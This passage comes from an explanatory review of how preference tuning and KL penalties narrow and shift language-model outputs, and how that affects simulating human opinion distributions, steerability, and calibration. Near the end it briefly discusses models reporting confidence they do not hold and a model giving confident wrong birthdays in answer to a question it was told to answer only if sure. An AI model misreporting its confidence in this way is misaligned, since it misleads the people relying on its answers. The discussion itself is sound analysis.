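| 60% | 69% | 77% | 99% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 86% |

The model reproduces the raters' 60% when the starting model is evenly split and β is 1. Other combinations can match it only by coincidence. With β at 0.1, for example, the starting model would have to say yes 2.5% of the time. If the starting model already leans towards yes, its lean adds to the raters', and the tuned model says yes more than 60% of the time even at β = 1. A smaller β also pushes the tuned model above 60% from an even start. Only the ratio r/β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

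According to Slocum and colleagues, β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so tuning raises the raters' shares to between the tenth and the hundredth power. If a model starts out equally likely to give either of two answers, an 80/20 preference among raters becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001% at β = 0.1. The same arithmetic applies to choices that nobody cares much about, such as which of two synonyms to use. If 55% of raters prefer one, a model tuned at β = 0.1 uses it 88% of the time.

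Whether this amplification does harm depends on why raters disagree. Slocum and colleagues note that much of the disagreement in their training data is probably random error, in which case amplification works like a majority vote and filters it out. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) explains that such error arises when raters under time pressure rely on superficial features, and when a forced choice records a preference from someone who has none. A 60/40 split among raters may therefore reflect the rating task more than what people value.

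### Evidence counted more than once

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the reward tilt as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The starting model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. Training is then a form of variational inference, which searches the distributions a network can represent for the one closest to the posterior.

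This reading explains the 69% in the table. The starting model has already learned from text that 60% of people say yes, and training then treats the raters' 60% as new evidence for yes. If both figures describe the same population, training counts the same fact twice. At β = 0.1, it counts the raters' 60% ten times, in addition to the prior.

Korbak and colleagues meant this reading as a defence of the KL penalty. Without one, even a preference of 51% to 49% would become 100% to 0%, however well the reward captures what people want. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) goes further, arguing that a KL penalty prevents collapse because every answer with some probability at the start keeps some at the optimum. That is true, but the guarantee is weak. In the 80/20 case, the minority answer keeps a probability of one in a million, which is too low to make a difference to a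 user.

The Bayesian view also distinguishes choosing a bad target from failing to reach a good one. Real training may stop well short of its target. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that using an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set KL distance, and it treats the Bayesian result as only suggestive of what happens in practice. The percentages in the table therefore describe the result of training to the end on the objective, and actual models may be less extreme.

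### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, coined "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a minority's preferences have almost no effect on the model. They attribute it more to the starting model than to a small β. Suppose that model produces one response 999 times as often as another, and 60% of raters prefer the rare one. At β = 1, tuning only lowers the ratio to 666 to 1, so the raters have almost no influence.

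Starting models often favor one response this strongly. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the starting models' relative probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward models' preferences were far more moderate. Length may be the reason. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long response is usually far less likely than a short one, regardless of content.

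To fix this, Xiao and colleagues remove the starting model from the penalty. They maximise the average of r(y) − ln π(y), where the average of −ln π(y) is the model's entropy, which is higher when its answers are more varied. At the optimum, each answer's probability is exp(r(y)) divided by the sum of that quantity over all answers. This is the Bradley–Terry share, so a 60/40 preference stays 60/40. But the starting model's role in the penalty had also kept out gibberish. With the new term, OPT-1.3B's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its text is, rose from about 7 to more than 2,300. They therefore apply the entropy term only to responses that are reasonably likely under the starting model, and keep the ordinary penalty for the rest.

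This conditional version reduced the divergence between Llama-2-7B's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57, and for OPT-1.3B from 1.16 to 0.68. The comparison is with a reward model, so it doesn't establish a better match to people. The Llama responses also grew from 108 to 254 tokens on average, and their reported entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the added term is supposed to raise it.

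### The direction of KL divergence

KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. In the earlier example, 60% of people say yes and Model B says yes 99% of the time. KL(people‖B) is 1.18 nats because it averages over people's answers, and 40% of those are "no", which B almost never says. KL(B‖people) is 0.46 nats because it averages over B's answers, which are almost all "yes". When a model is fitted to a target, KL(target‖model) is called the forward direction and KL(model‖target) the reverse.

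*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that preference tuning loses variety because its target, π*, is already collapsed when β is small. Even a perfect optimiser would still say yes 99% of the time. A popular explanation instead blames the asymmetry between the two directions of KL. Reverse KL, which preference tuning minimises, is supposed to be "mode-seeking", so that a model settles on one peak of the target and ignores the others. Forward KL is supposed to be "mass-covering", so switching to it should restore the variety. This intuition holds for models too simple to fit their target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two separate peaks, but a flexible enough model can match its target in either direction.

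Making the penalty forward, KL(π₀‖π), changes the optimum to

π(y) = β π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. From a 60/40 start with the same raters, this gives 92% yes at β = 0.1, compared with 99% under the usual penalty. At β = 0.01 it gives 99% as well. A forward penalty of the same weight narrows the distribution less, but a weak enough one still leads to collapse.

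GX-Chen and colleagues identify two common settings in which the target distribution is itself collapsed. The first is a weak penalty. At β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as one that was equally likely under the starting model. The second is an equal reward for every correct answer, as in training on mathematics. The rewards then cancel, so correct answers keep the odds they had relative to each other in the starting model. If one correct solution was fifteen times as likely as another before training, it is also fifteen times as likely in the target, for any β.

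### Why equal rewards can still collapse

In theory, rewarding correctness should preserve the relative probabilities of correct answers. Dymetman shows that as β approaches zero, the target distribution becomes the starting model's distribution with wrong answers filtered out. In a toy case with five answers, three of them correct, the probabilities of the correct answers double from 10%, 22% and 18% to 20%, 44% and 36%.

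The results look worse in practice. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce either "1" or "2", with the same reward for both. With the standard objective, all but one run across a range of penalties and random seeds ended up producing only one number, usually the "1" that the base model already preferred.

Dymetman's explanation is that real networks cannot represent the filtered model exactly. When β is small, training selects whichever available distribution makes the fewest errors, even if it is badly lopsided. In the toy case, a distribution that is 98% correct but gives one answer 88% probability is selected over one that is 93% correct and preserves the balance almost perfectly.

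Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the change to the path that training takes. Each answer's update is proportional to its current probability multiplied by its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose that two correct answers have probabilities of 60% and 30%, and a wrong one has 10%. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the average reward is 0.9. Both correct answers then have an advantage of 0.1, but their updates are proportional to 0.06 and 0.03. The more likely answer gains more, which makes its next update even larger relative to the other's.

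A KL penalty counteracts this drift, but it isn't clear how often it is enough to prevent it. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) reports a small simulation in which a standard reinforcement learning algorithm kept both rewarded regions with any penalty. Self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that has seen a correct solution teaches the model, collapsed at every penalty strength. The optimum for self-distillation can itself favour solutions that are already likely, since they tend to resemble the ones the teacher has seen.

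### Narrowing and shifting

Post-training can make a model worse at predicting people by narrowing its answers, so that it gives the same favourite more often, or by shifting them, so that its favourite changes. Binz and colleagues found in their check on randomness that accuracy fell too, which implies at least some shifting.

Under the reward tilt, if raters prefer the answer the starting model already gives most often, its probability can only grow. If they prefer the rival answer, lowering β first evens out the distribution, then makes the rival more likely once β falls below a threshold. GX-Chen and colleagues give this threshold as the reward gap divided by the gap in starting log-probabilities. In the bottom row of the table, the starting model answers no nine times in ten, so the flip comes at β = 0.405/2.197, or about 0.18. A modest majority of raters can therefore reverse a strong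 tendency in the training text.

Raters' preference for familiar responses can narrow a distribution even when they have no view on the question. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters favour responses to which the base model assigns high probability, even among equally correct ones. Suppose this preference adds c ln π₀(y) to the reward. The tilt then raises the starting probabilities to the power 1 + c/β. With c and β both at 0.1, a 60/40 split becomes 69/31, even though raters prefer neither answer for its content.

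Reward models can also disagree with the raters they are supposed to represent, which makes shifting possible. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated particular features of responses to test for such biases and found that the reward model's preference conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations. If the bias is strong enough, training can promote an answer that neither the base model nor most people would choose.

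Rewarding correctness either narrows the model's distribution or shifts its most likely answer, depending on what people usually answer. Suppose 60% of people get a trick question wrong, and a base model has learned this split. A reward of 1 for the correct answer, at β = 0.1, makes the model correct more than 99.9% of the time, so its most likely answer is no longer the typical human one. If 60% of people had been right, the same reward would only have narrowed the distribution. Either effect would change the model's answers in psychology experiments only if it carried over to questions outside the training set.

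The chat format could also contribute. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) lists chat templates among the known causes of lost diversity. Assistants answer some questions differently from people at large, so a template that calls for an assistant's reply might shift the answers as well as narrow their range. But the chat format can't be the whole cause, because post-trained models also predict people worse on plain text.

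### The stage at which variety falls

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* measured the loss of diversity at each training stage for three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Think was trained to reason step by step before answering, Instruct was trained to answer directly, and RL-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The researchers sampled sixteen answers to each prompt in fifteen tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives each stage's change in diversity as a share of the base model's diversity.

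| Version | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety before preference tuning began, so the reward tilt cannot have caused that loss. A model trained by imitation copies the spread of its examples, and Think's examples came from only two other models. Instruct started from the imitation-trained Think model, but its examples came from a wider set of sources. It recovered some of the lost variety, which left more for DPO to remove. Turning off Think's reasoning when it answered lowered its accuracy on hard tasks and did not restore the variety.

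RL-Zero's 93% is weak support for the theory that correctness rewards preserve the balance among correct answers, because the RL-Zero models had learned little. On a set of school mathematics problems they were right 50% to 61% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think, so training had hardly begun to filter out wrong answers. Think's small gain in the last stage is harder for Sinha and colleagues to explain, since that stage had no KL penalty to slow a collapse, although Think had little variety left to lose.

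Other studies disagree about which training stage reduces diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work in which imitation preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed short stories through the training of two other model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, and measured how predictable the stories were to an unrelated base model. Imitation made the stories 9% and 25% less surprising per token, and DPO made them no more predictable. DPO did make the stories more predictable to each family's own final model, which suggests that it added a style specific to that family. Differences in data could explain much of the disagreement, because *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that imitation can leave a model's answers either too similar or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset.

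Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When the researchers compared only correct answers, less than 10% of Olmo 3's loss remained on one set of coding problems, compared with 57% to 64% in mathematics and 83% in following precise instructions. Think lost 78% of the base model's diversity in conversations about values, but researchers can't make the same correction there because there is no answer key to identify errors. These measurements also compare a model's answers only with one another, so they can miss shifting entirely. A model that exchanged one favourite for another and kept the same spread would show no loss. To find the stage at which favourites change, researchers would have to score the same checkpoints on human choices.

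## Has the model lost its knowledge of people, or only stopped showing it?

Suppose 60% of a group answer yes to a question. Before post-training, a model reproduced this split, but now it answers yes 99% of the time. The model may have lost the information that 40% of the group disagree, or it may still have that information but no longer use it when choosing an answer. Either would explain the poor scores on games and psychology experiments, because those scores depend only on the probabilities the model gives to each answer.

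Asking the model directly can help to show whether it has lost the knowledge or only stopped showing it. Suppose 60% of people say yes to a question. If the knowledge is gone, the model should estimate that figure badly, perhaps at 95%, and when told to answer as somebody in the minority, it should still say yes or give an unconvincing no. If the knowledge is intact, its estimate should be near 60% and it should argue the minority's case well. A model might also state the right split but be unable to produce answers in that proportion, which would mean that it still has the knowledge but can no longer use it in every way it once could.

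Neither test is conclusive. A model can fail because it misunderstood the request, even if it still has the knowledge. If it succeeds, some knowledge has survived, but the base model may have had more. The best evidence would come from giving the base and post-trained models the same request, but few studies do that.

### Stating a split and producing it

Meister and colleagues tested five post-trained models with their three methods of reading a distribution from a model. Each model had to estimate how particular groups of people would answer two sets of survey questions and how likely they would say they were to read certain books. The table gives the average total variation distance from the groups' real answers, so lower is better.

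| Model | Stated estimate | Thirty sampled answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

An even split across the options would score 0.363. All five models were more accurate when they stated the distribution than when they wrote out thirty answers, but part of that gap is sampling noise. Thirty answers drawn from the true distribution would still miss it by 0.115 on average. If the squares of this noise and the model's own error add, as they do for independent errors, the noise explains most of the gap for GPT-3.5, about half for GPT-4 and just over a quarter for Claude Opus. The finding still holds after this rough correction.

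Token probabilities have no such noise, yet they did worse than an even split. GPT-4's main problem was overconfidence, since adjusting its temperature cut the distance from 0.550 to 0.273. The same adjustment barely helped Llama 3 70B, whose distance only fell to 0.469, so its probabilities probably favoured the wrong answers in addition to being overconfident.

On the American questions, GPT-4's stated estimates were more accurate than crd workers' guesses about how each group had answered (0.204 against 0.250, where lower is better). But human guesses are a low standard. Meister and colleagues point out that people are poor judges of what the opposing party thinks, and that nobody would base a survey on such guesses.

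Meister and colleagues tested no base models, so their results can't show that post-training caused the gap. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) compares base and post-trained models on distributions written into the prompt. A prompt might ask for A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, with the model giving one answer per call over 200 calls. Three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters missed their targets by about 0.20 on average, and their post-trained versions by 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54. In the OLMo 2 family, the error grew at every stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after imitation, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Extra training in itself doesn't seem to be the cause, because a version of Qwen2.5 with much more pretraining on code sampled about as well as the original.

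These tests require no knowledge of people, because the prompt contains the answer. When told to choose A 70% of the time, GPT-4o chose it in all 200 calls, yet it described the distribution correctly when asked. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports the same gap in a much smaller post-trained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. For a coin that should land heads once in 200 tosses, the model gave heads a probability of 68%. One to three GPU-hours of training on such tasks lowered this to 4%, which is still eight times the correct 0.5%. The improvement carried over to types of distribution not in the training set and to opinion splits written into the prompt.

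Jang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on 100 survey questions from the Pew Research Center. When it answered as 100 different personas, the pooled answers were 0.46 away from the real distribution. When it stated the percentages directly, the distance was 0.22. A persona's answer rarely changed when the question was repeated. When the researchers asked a persona the same question fifty times, all fifty answers were identical in 57% of cases.

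Across the 100 questions, GPT-4o's errors in simulating people were almost completely uncorrelated with its errors in describing their opinions. If it simulated people badly because it knew too little about a topic, it should also have described opinion on that topic badly. When the researchers shuffled the answer options and varied the wording from call to call, the distance between simulated and real answers fell from 0.46 to 0.36. That drop alone proves little, because almost any added variety would help a model that keeps repeating itself. But the differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans also moved closer to the real ones, with the correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.68, which is better evidence. Reordering the options gives the model no new information about Americans, so it must already have known about these differences.

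### Questions that unite people and questions that divide them

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 datasets into a single benchmark, with moral dilemmas, gambles, personality tests, jokes and large international surveys. They tested how well 45 models could predict the way a group's answers divide. The score compares the model's error with that of an even split:

S = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U))

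P is the human distribution, Q is the model's, and U is the even split. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one no better than an even split scores 0. On the 60/40 question, the even split is only 0.10 away from the human distribution. A model that says yes 99% of the time is 0.39 away, so dividing by 0.10 would give it a score of −290. To avoid such extremes, Hu and colleagues divide by the even split's average distance over the whole dataset. If that average were 0.335, the figure for the benchmark's general-population questions, the same model would score −16.

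The best score, 40.8, went to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Ten models scored below zero.

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions and grouped the questions by how much people disagreed. They measured disagreement by normalized entropy, which is 0 when everybody gives the same answer and 1 when people divide evenly across the options. Where people largely agreed, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew (r = −0.942) and disappeared near an entropy of 0.8, above which post-training lowered the score. For a yes-or-no question, 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24. The 60/40 question has an entropy of 0.97, well inside the range where post-training lowers the score. The correlation is so strong partly because each point averages many questions, and individual questions vary much more.

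Hu and colleagues read the base models' predictions from token probabilities but asked the post-trained models to state percentages, because every post-trained model they checked scored much worse on token probabilities, often far below zero. Using each model's better method is fair for a researcher choosing which model to use. But it doesn't isolate what post-training did to a model's knowledge, because the task changes along with the model. Grief-Albert and colleagues' survey results suggest that asking base models for percentages would not have helped them much, because post-trained models were generally better at stating distributions.

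The base models may also lead on divided questions partly because their predictions are vague. A model with no information about people will do well where they are evenly split if it always predicts an even split, though it will do badly where they agree. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored only 1.2 overall, barely better than such a model would.

Still, the post-trained models' losses on divided questions are harder to dismiss than a narrow set of sampled answers, because they appear in the models' stated estimates. The reward tilt explains why a model might say "yes" 99% of the time, but it doesn't directly explain why the same model would estimate that 85% of a group say yes when only 60% do, since the percentage is itself the answer. Hu and colleagues blame a training objective that settles on one peak of the distribution, but GX-Chen and colleagues dispute this. Post-trained models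 seem to overestimate how much people agree, as they did on *BehaviorBench*.

### Why large post-trained models still came out ahead

Hu and colleagues tried to separate the harm from the benefit with a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of post-training into a part that passes through the spread of a model's predictions and a part that doesn't. Post-training reduced the normalized entropy of the predictions by 0.11, and in their regression each unit of entropy was associated with a gain of 15.6 points. The narrower predictions therefore accounted for a loss of 1.74 points. The rest of the effect was a gain of 6.46 points, for a net gain of 4.72.

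The paper attributes the gain to better instruction-following. But all the post-trained models stated percentages and none of the base models did, so the 6.46-point gain also includes any advantage of stating over simulating. The regression also assumes that extra spread has the same effect on every question, although it should help where people disagree and hurt where they agree. The two figures suggest that post-training does both good and harm, but they don't measure either exactly.

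The net effect depends on the size of the model. In all five pairs with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the base model scored higher. Among the eight larger pairs, the post-trained model won seven. Some of the scores were:

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.6 | −21.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13.8 | 9.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 15.9 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.2 | 16.6 |
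| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.3 | 27.6 |

A likely reason is that stating a distribution is a separate task. The model has to understand that it should forecast a group's answers instead of giving its own, draw on what it knows about the group, and turn that knowledge into sensible percentages. Large post-trained models are good at tasks like this. Across eight models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of academic knowledge and reasoning, but only at 0.48 with a mathematics contest. Letting models reason for longer made almost no difference. The overall score also averages all the questions, so large gains on questions where people agree can outweigh losses on questions where they don't.

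Even the best models had trouble with particular groups and topics. All five leading models scored lower, by 1.3 to 4.6 points, when asked to represent a narrower group instead of the general population. The drop was largest for groups defined by religious practice (9.9 points) and smallest for gender (1.2), on questions chosen because the groups differed. The best models also often did worse than predicting an even split of answers on Machiavellian attitudes, belief in conspiracies and ratings of jokes. Hu and colleagues suspect that post-training suppresses views developers disapprove of. That would fit the results on the first two topics, but it's less clear why it would affect ratings of jokes.

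### Training a model to take one side

Released models differ from their base versions in too many ways to show how a loss of descriptive accuracy comes about. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) produced such a loss deliberately. (Itai Shapira is not the Shapira who led the study of games.) They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, which reflects how comfortable a person is with uncertainty. This is one of six dimensions in the questions. Others set individual choice against loyalty to the group, or equality against respect for authority.

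For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model to choose one side and another copy to choose the opposite side. They did this with GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. They kept about half the questions for testing, including every question about work and family, and measured three things:

- The default is the side the model chooses when the prompt mentions no perspective.
- For steerability, the prompt describes one side and tells the model to answer accordingly, even if it would otherwise recommend something else. A question counts only if the model follows the instruction for both sides.
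- For recognition, the prompt describes one side and asks which of the two answers expresses it. The model again has to be right for both sides.

A model that always picks the same answer therefore scores zero on steerability and recognition, and one that guesses at random scores 25%. The table shows averages over Llama 3.1's twelve training runs. The last column shows results after a further round of training on recognition questions alone.

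| | Before | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerable to both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

Dierking and colleagues call the change in the first row default collapse. It was just as strong on work and family questions, so the model had learned to favour a value, not just a set of answers. It also appeared after RLHF and DPO, and it didn't require unanimous raters. RLHF amplified the majority preference, as the reward tilt predicts. With a very weak penalty for leaving the starting model, it produced a default of 93% when three quarters of the preference labels favoured the trained side, about the same as with unanimous labels, and 70% when only 55% of the labels did.

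The size of the tilt can't fully explain the changes in steerability. Under DPO, steerability stayed above 80% with the strongest penalty and fell below 25% with the weakest, as one would expect if the tilt were responsible. But when the RLHF models answered in their own words, steerability fell with longer training, and a weaker penalty did not lower it.

### "Cannot" and "will not"

A model that ignores an instruction to take the other side may be unable to tell what that side would say, or it may be able to tell and still give its trained answer. The recognition test is meant to separate these cases, because a model in the second case should still be able to pick out the right answer. Recognition also failed on most of the questions where steering failed, which suggests that inability is the more common problem. On a smaller set of questions, the models recognised the answer but still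 didn't give it.

To test this link, the recognition training used recognition questions about both sides, without instructions to adopt either. After a small number of updates, both recognition and steerability rose from near zero to over 90%, while most models kept their trained default. The recovery was nearly as strong on work and family questions, which none of the training had covered. Because the knowledge returned so quickly, even on untrained topics, it was probably never erased.

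"Cannot" may also be too strong a word. In the recognition test, the model chooses between two options, the same format in which training had always rewarded one side. A model with a strong habit of picking the individualist option will fail the test even if it understands collectivism well. The free-form answers support this reading. When Llama 3.1 could be steered to both sides on less than 1% of the multiple-choice questions, its written answers still leaned towards the opposing side when it was prompted to take that side. A judge model rated them 4.9 on average, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement. The starting model had scored 6.3, so one-sided training had weakened the ability without removing it.

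The recovery also has weaknesses as evidence. Recognition ended at 94%, well above the initial 76%, so the extra training must have taught the models something new about the task. Dierking and colleagues also note that the recognition and steering prompts are worded alike, so training on one could more easily improve the other. In seven of the twelve final models, the letters of the two options together had less than 20% of the probability, so those models' results depend on comparing small probabilities. But steerability still averaged 95% in the five models that kept at least half the probability on the letters.

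A second experiment used real opinions, taken from Pew survey questions on which majorities of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans held opposite views. Before training, Llama 3.1 recognised both groups' positions on only 13% of the questions, though it could be steered to both on 46%. One-sided training lowered steerability to 31% but raised recognition to 33%, so the two don't always fall together. Recognition training then raised them to 66% and 64%, far above where they had started. So it either taught the model what the groups believe or enabled it to use knowledge it couldn't apply even before the one-sided training.

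Dierking and colleagues say they did not intend the experiment to describe deployed models. Their training rewarded the same side on every question and included no practice in taking the other. Commercial post-training mixes many goals, including instruction following, which should help preserve steerability. GPT-4.1 mini had also been through ordinary post-training before the experiment began, so the results show how further one-sided training affects an assistant, not how the first round affects a base model. The experiment shows that post-training can severely reduce steerability, but not how much it has done so in released chatbots. The researchers cite earlier work in which released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models across a broad range of tasks. They also propose a training objective that would control how often each perspective appears by default.

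### Default, access and knowledge

The best-established losses are in what a model says by default. After recognition training, Llama 3.1 took the side it was trained on about nine times in ten when the prompt didn't specify a side, but it almost always took the other side when prompted to. A narrow range of answers to a neutral prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost its knowledge of how people differ.

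A model that can state a distribution but not produce it has lost access to its knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. This matters little to someone who wants to know how opinion divides, because they can ask for the percentages. Someone who needs simulated respondents can draw answers at random from those percentages, as Meister and colleagues suggest. That works for a single question, but it doesn't produce a person whose answers are consistent across a whole questionnaire, or a player who remembers an insult from three rounds ago. Most steerability failures in the one-sided experiment also look like losses of access, since brief training reversed them.

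The evidence that post-trained models have lost knowledge is weaker, but there is some. When asked how people split on a divisive question, they give answers that are too lopsided. Li and colleagues found that further training on the test domains did not close the gap in next-token prediction, which is hard to explain if the knowledge is only hidden. In the bargaining games, some post-trained models misjudged which offers people would accept. But the researchers took those predictions from next-word probabilities, the method that suits post-trained models least, and nobody asked the models to state what share of people would accept.

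A fairer test would give a base model and its post-trained version the same small amount of new human data, then score both on experiments outside their training data. If the post-trained model quickly caught up, it would have had the knowledge all along. If it stayed behind both when stating percentages and when simulating answers, post-training would have destroyed some of that knowledge.

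## Is overconfidence about facts a failure of alignment?

When a question has a right answer, researchers can compare a model's confidence with how often its answers are right. Post-trained models are often overconfident by this test. For example, they might assign 95% probability to answers that are right only 75% of the time. Whether that makes them less aligned depends partly on whether the model's replies express that 95% confidence.

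### Two early measurements

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic's models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The prompt listed the options with letters, and the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each letter. The largest base models were well calibrated. Calibration improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt, but it depended on the format. When the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", the models chose it too rarely, and accuracy and calibration got worse.

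In a quick side experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested a version of their model trained with RLHF. Its probabilities were far too extreme, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed them on three different sets of questions. With two options, this divides the log-odds by 2.5, so a confidence of 89% becomes 70%. Since adjusting one number fixed most of the problem, RLHF had probably sharpened the model's probabilities without destroying the information in them. They warn that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature can't undo.

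OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the effect widely known with two charts of GPT-4's confidence against its accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The base model's confidence closely matches its accuracy, but the post-trained model's does not. The two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so the loss of calibration did not come from a loss of knowledge. Post-training also greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, so it made the model more truthful by one measure while worsening its calibration.

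### Why log loss produces calibration

Both studies measured confidence using the probabilities of single letters. Nakkiran and colleagues asked whether the same holds for free-form answers, measuring confidence by how many sampled replies agree in meaning. Their theory formalizes the idea that a miscalibrated model could easily have been improved.

Take all the questions on which the model has confidence c, and let a be the share of them it gets right. Now multiply the probability of every reply that gives its favourite answer by exp(τ), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. The average log loss changes by

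ln(1 − c + c exp(τ)) − aτ

At τ = 0 the slope of this expression is c − a, the gap between confidence and accuracy. A slightly negative τ therefore lowers the loss if the model is overconfident, and a slightly positive τ lowers it if the model is underconfident. If c equals a, no adjustment helps. For a model that is 70% confident and right 60% of the time, the best adjustment lowers the loss by about 0.023 nats per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this type can lower its log loss.

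Training will find such an improvement only if the model can learn it easily. A model writes one token at a time, so to make every reply that amounts to "Paris" a little less likely, it must estimate before the first word how likely it is to give that answer. The researchers tested this by training small add-ons to predict, from the question alone, how often a model would give each answer. The models and answer styles for which the predictions were accurate were also better calibrated. The researchers have proved only some of the steps from training to calibration, so much of the evidence is experimental.

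A reward for correct answers does not guarantee calibration. A model scored only on being right does best by always giving the likelier answer, like Model B on the 60/40 question. If what it has learned supports that answer at 60%, assigning it a probability of 60% minimizes log loss, but assigning it 100% maximizes the reward. Preference tuning with a weak penalty pushes the same way, through the reward tilt. A model trained on a reward may still be calibrated, but we no longer have a reason to expect it to be.

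Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions, and sampled 50 replies to each question. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and the small ones did as well as the large ones. Many post-trained models were not well calibrated, and most of those were overconfident.

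The most informative comparison is between three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version trained further by imitation, and a version trained by imitation and then DPO. The DPO version was badly calibrated, and the other two were better. That fits the theory, because imitation uses log loss and DPO doesn't. But the comparison covers only one model family, and the DPO stage also added new data.

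Reasoning step by step can also make models poorly calibrated, even base models. On school mathematics problems, the base models' most common answer was almost always right, but it made up only a weak plurality of the 50 replies, so the models were underconfident. The theory predicts poor calibration here, because a model that has to work out an answer can't estimate in advance what it will be. Post-trained models that reasoned in steps were underconfident on the school problems and overconfident on harder ones.

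### Answering is not the same as claiming to be sure

A post-trained model can be defended against the charge of overconfidence. As Wagner and Abend argued, its token probabilities describe what it will do, so answering "Paris" in all of fifty samples doesn't amount to a claim that Paris is certain to be right. Similarly, a doctor who would give the same patient the same diagnosis fifty times is giving her best judgement each time, not claiming to be certain, and a patient who wants to know how sure she is has to ask.

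If a model says "I'm 95% sure" but is right only about 70% of the time when it says this, it has misinformed people. This may be an honest mistake if the model contains no better estimate, but it looks more like dishonesty if the model contains one and reports something else. Kadavath and colleagues treat calibration as part of honesty, arguing that an honest system has to evaluate its own confidence accurately and report it faithfully.

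Developers now explicitly ask for calibration. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and open about its confidence. The constitution's honesty rules cover sincere assertions, not role-play or arguing a side on request. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Both documents concern a model's statements to people, so a model with very peaked probabilities could satisfy them if it answered "I'm not sure, but probably Paris" fifty times out of fifty.

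The defence has a limit, because most answers come without a stated probability. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. By the sampling measure, the model's confidence was suitably low, because its answers disagreed. But a user who asks only once can't see that disagreement. They get a single date with no warning, and since the model was told to respond only if it knew, giving a date amounts to claiming to know it.

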